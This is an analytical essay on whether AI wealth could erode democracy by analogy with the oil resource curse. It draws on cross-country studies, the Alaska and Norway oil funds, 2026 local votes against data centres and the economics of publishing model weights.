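Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses, but robots don't need that incentive. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. However, if voters can redistribute wealth more easily, its owners have more reason to weaken democracy first. Garfinkel largely agrees with Trammell and Patel about what voters would want, but differs on whether voters would still be able to get it.

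Trammell and Patel also argue that people who aren't needed to run an economy can still have power because they can disrupt it. The history of some oil states supports this. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource rents, a little over $8,000 per person, and both had long-serving autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

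Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would remain credible, because a government with advanced AI could identify organisers early and send drones against an uprising. A ruler who gave in could also take the benefits back once the threat had passed.

AI might also give ordinary people new ways to cause disruption. Trammell and Patel mention engineered viruses, which a single angry person might use to blackmail the rich. A virus would be a terrible substitute for a strike, which needs many people to agree, does limited damage and ends when the employer gives in. Nobody can call back a virus after releasing it. Trammell and Patel want people to have enough power to demand a say in how laws are made, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to going to the gym, since people used to stay fit through physical work and now have to exercise on purpose, but they don't say what the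 political equivalent of a gym would be.

### Oil and democracy

Ross tested the rentier argument with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. The test compared each government's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with the country's fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. It controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the government's previous score.

Ross estimates that a country as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP, loses 1.5 points. The loss is larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field that exports $10 billion a year lowers the score by 0.93 points if income is $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Exports of food and other farm goods, which employ far more people, had no such effect.

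Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that these controls miss. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time, and when Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011) focused on this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They collected data going back to 1800 and looked closely at 53 countries that relied on resources. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of these countries and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical tests also found no sign of a *resource curse*, the claim that resource wealth harms a country's politics or economy.

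Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They point out that an oil state can become more democratic and still fall behind countries without oil, as happened after about 1980. The table shows the annual likelihood of a transition to democracy. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 worth of oil and gas production per person.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
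|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

If the later rates applied for all 22 years, a country without oil would have a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic, and one with oil a 29 percent chance. For countries producing more than $500 per person, the yearly rate after 1980 was only 0.74 percent.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received oil profits. Foreign companies kept much of the money until governments seized their oil fields or renegotiated contracts, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove this shift was the cause. The effect is also modest, since they estimate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores, even among oil-rich autocracies after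 1984.

If they are right about the cause, a government that took most of the income from AI might become less answerable to its citizens than one that left it with private companies. Companies that kept the income would have the money to influence politics themselves, and these data don't measure that influence.

Later research mostly supports a resource curse in autocracies. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. The evidence is mixed on whether oil harms countries that are already democratic, and some studies find that it makes them more stable. Petroleum is also the only resource that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy, so the finding may not apply to every kind of rent.

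A country's earlier institutions may matter more than its oil. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found initial evidence of a resource curse when they did not account for each country's earlier institutions. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that politics in Guyana, where companies recently found enormous oil deposits, has not changed in the way the resource curse predicts. *Curving the Resource Curse* (Pinckney, 2020) finds that oil appears to suppress major nonviolent protest only at relatively high levels.

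This is mildly reassuring for the rich democracies where most leading AI companies are based. But even oil states need some workers and soldiers, and AI income could become a much larger part of the economy than oil is in most of them. No democracy has yet had nearly all its citizens become economically unnecessary, so the effect is unknown.

### Dependence and abundance

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure resource wealth. Suppose two countries each mine $1,000 worth of metal per person. If income per person is $2,000 in the first and $50,000 in the second, mining makes up 50 percent of the first economy and 2 percent of the second. The countries are equally *abundant* in metal, but the first is far more *dependent* on it. If a civil war then destroyed half of the first country's other income, its dependence would rise to 67 percent without any new mines, and metal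 could appear to have caused the damage.

Viguié (2026), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, compares the two measures, abundance and dependence, for minerals such as lithium and cobalt, using data on 44 countries from 1970 to 2019. The study tests effects on economic growth, not democracy. Abundance had no consistent effect. Dependence appeared to reduce growth in some tests, but the largest effects were in rich countries such as Japan and Britain, where these minerals are a tiny part of the economy. When Viguié removed seven such countries, the estimated effect shrank by more than 80 percent. Viguié concludes that the apparent harm mostly reflects a flaw in the dependence measure.

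Ross's 2001 study used dependence, so it is open to this criticism. Andersen and Ross's transition rates use production per person, so they are better evidence. Viguié also considers harm to political institutions a more convincing form of the curse than slower growth, though mainly in countries whose institutions were already weak.

### Alaska and Norway

In 1976, Alaskans amended their state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. Since 1982, the state has paid every eligible resident an equal dividend each year. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, although consumer prices more than tripled over that period.

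The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 83 percent said no. But in 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled a year later that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, like other spending. By 2025 the fund held over $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident. The state withdraws about $5,000 per resident a year, and most of that now pays for public services.

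Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per person and aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, or about $9,000 per person. Parliament decides how to spend that money as part of the ordinary budget, and none of it is paid out as a dividend. Norwegians also pay high taxes, so their government still depends on them for most of its revenue. Alaska, by contrast, abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax.

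Norway and Alaska both had elections and working courts before they had much oil money. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had little corruption when companies found oil there in 1969. Alaska became a US state in 1959, so federal courts and the US Constitution also limited what its politicians could do. Their oil funds show that an existing democracy can share resource income widely, but not that a fund would make an autocratic government share it.

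Alaska's experience also suggests that people can't rely on a payment that politicians must approve every year. Universal basic capital would be harder to take away because people would own shares themselves, though a legislature could still tax those shares. A government could also pay all its resource income to residents and then tax some of it back, which would force it to justify its spending to them.

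### Votes against data centres

Voting gives people influence that doesn't depend on their value as workers. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), by the news organisation Capital B.

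These towns are not a random sample, since measures usually reach the ballot only where opposition is already strong. Still, the votes show that residents of small towns can obstruct some of the world's richest companies. A data centre needs a particular piece of land and a grid connection, and local people often have a say over both.

People who can refuse a project don't automatically get a share of its income. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $500 million in profit in one town and $480 million in the next-best town. The first town can't demand more than $20 million, because the owner would build in the second town instead. If every suitable town belonged to a state that negotiated for all of them, the state could demand up to $500 million. So far, voters have mostly restricted construction, which protects them from its downsides but doesn't give them any of the profits.

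Under the resource prediction, this kind of influence would become more valuable as land rents rose. But companies would have more reason to persuade state or national governments to overrule local votes, and they could build many robot factories and solar farms where hardly anyone lives. The US government owns about 28 percent of the country's land, including about 80 percent of Nevada, so Congress and federal agencies, not nearby towns, make the decisions about many of the emptiest sites.

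### Influence over ideas

A local vote can't stop an idea in the same way. If a town refuses a data centre, the same AI model can run in another town, and people in the first can still use it or lose their jobs to it. Moving a model is much easier than moving a factory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Its owner would still need chips and electricity there, so voters would have real influence over the model only if most places with suitable hardware acted together.

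National legislatures have more influence over ideas that depend on legal protection. A patent is useful only where courts enforce it, so an owner can't avoid a country's patent law by moving abroad while still selling there. The legislature could shorten the patent's term or require the owner to license it cheaply. A company that keeps its model secret needs less help from the courts, but it still needs permission to sell to the country's customers. Threatening to withdraw that permission works best while those customers have money to spend.

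Sharing an idea is easier than sharing land. If a government divides an estate among a million people, each gets a tiny plot, but if it buys a model and publishes the weights, everyone with suitable hardware can use the whole model. Publication is also almost impossible to reverse, whereas politicians can cut a dividend in any year. That permanence is dangerous if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a government might have good reasons to keep such a model private.

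Publishing a model also gives up most of the income from owning it. Suppose a model saves its users $100 billion a year and its owner charges them $60 billion. A 50 percent tax on that income would raise $30 billion, which the government could divide equally among citizens. Publishing the model would instead let users keep the whole $100 billion, but the largest users would gain most. Someone with no business and no computer would benefit only if competition lowered prices.
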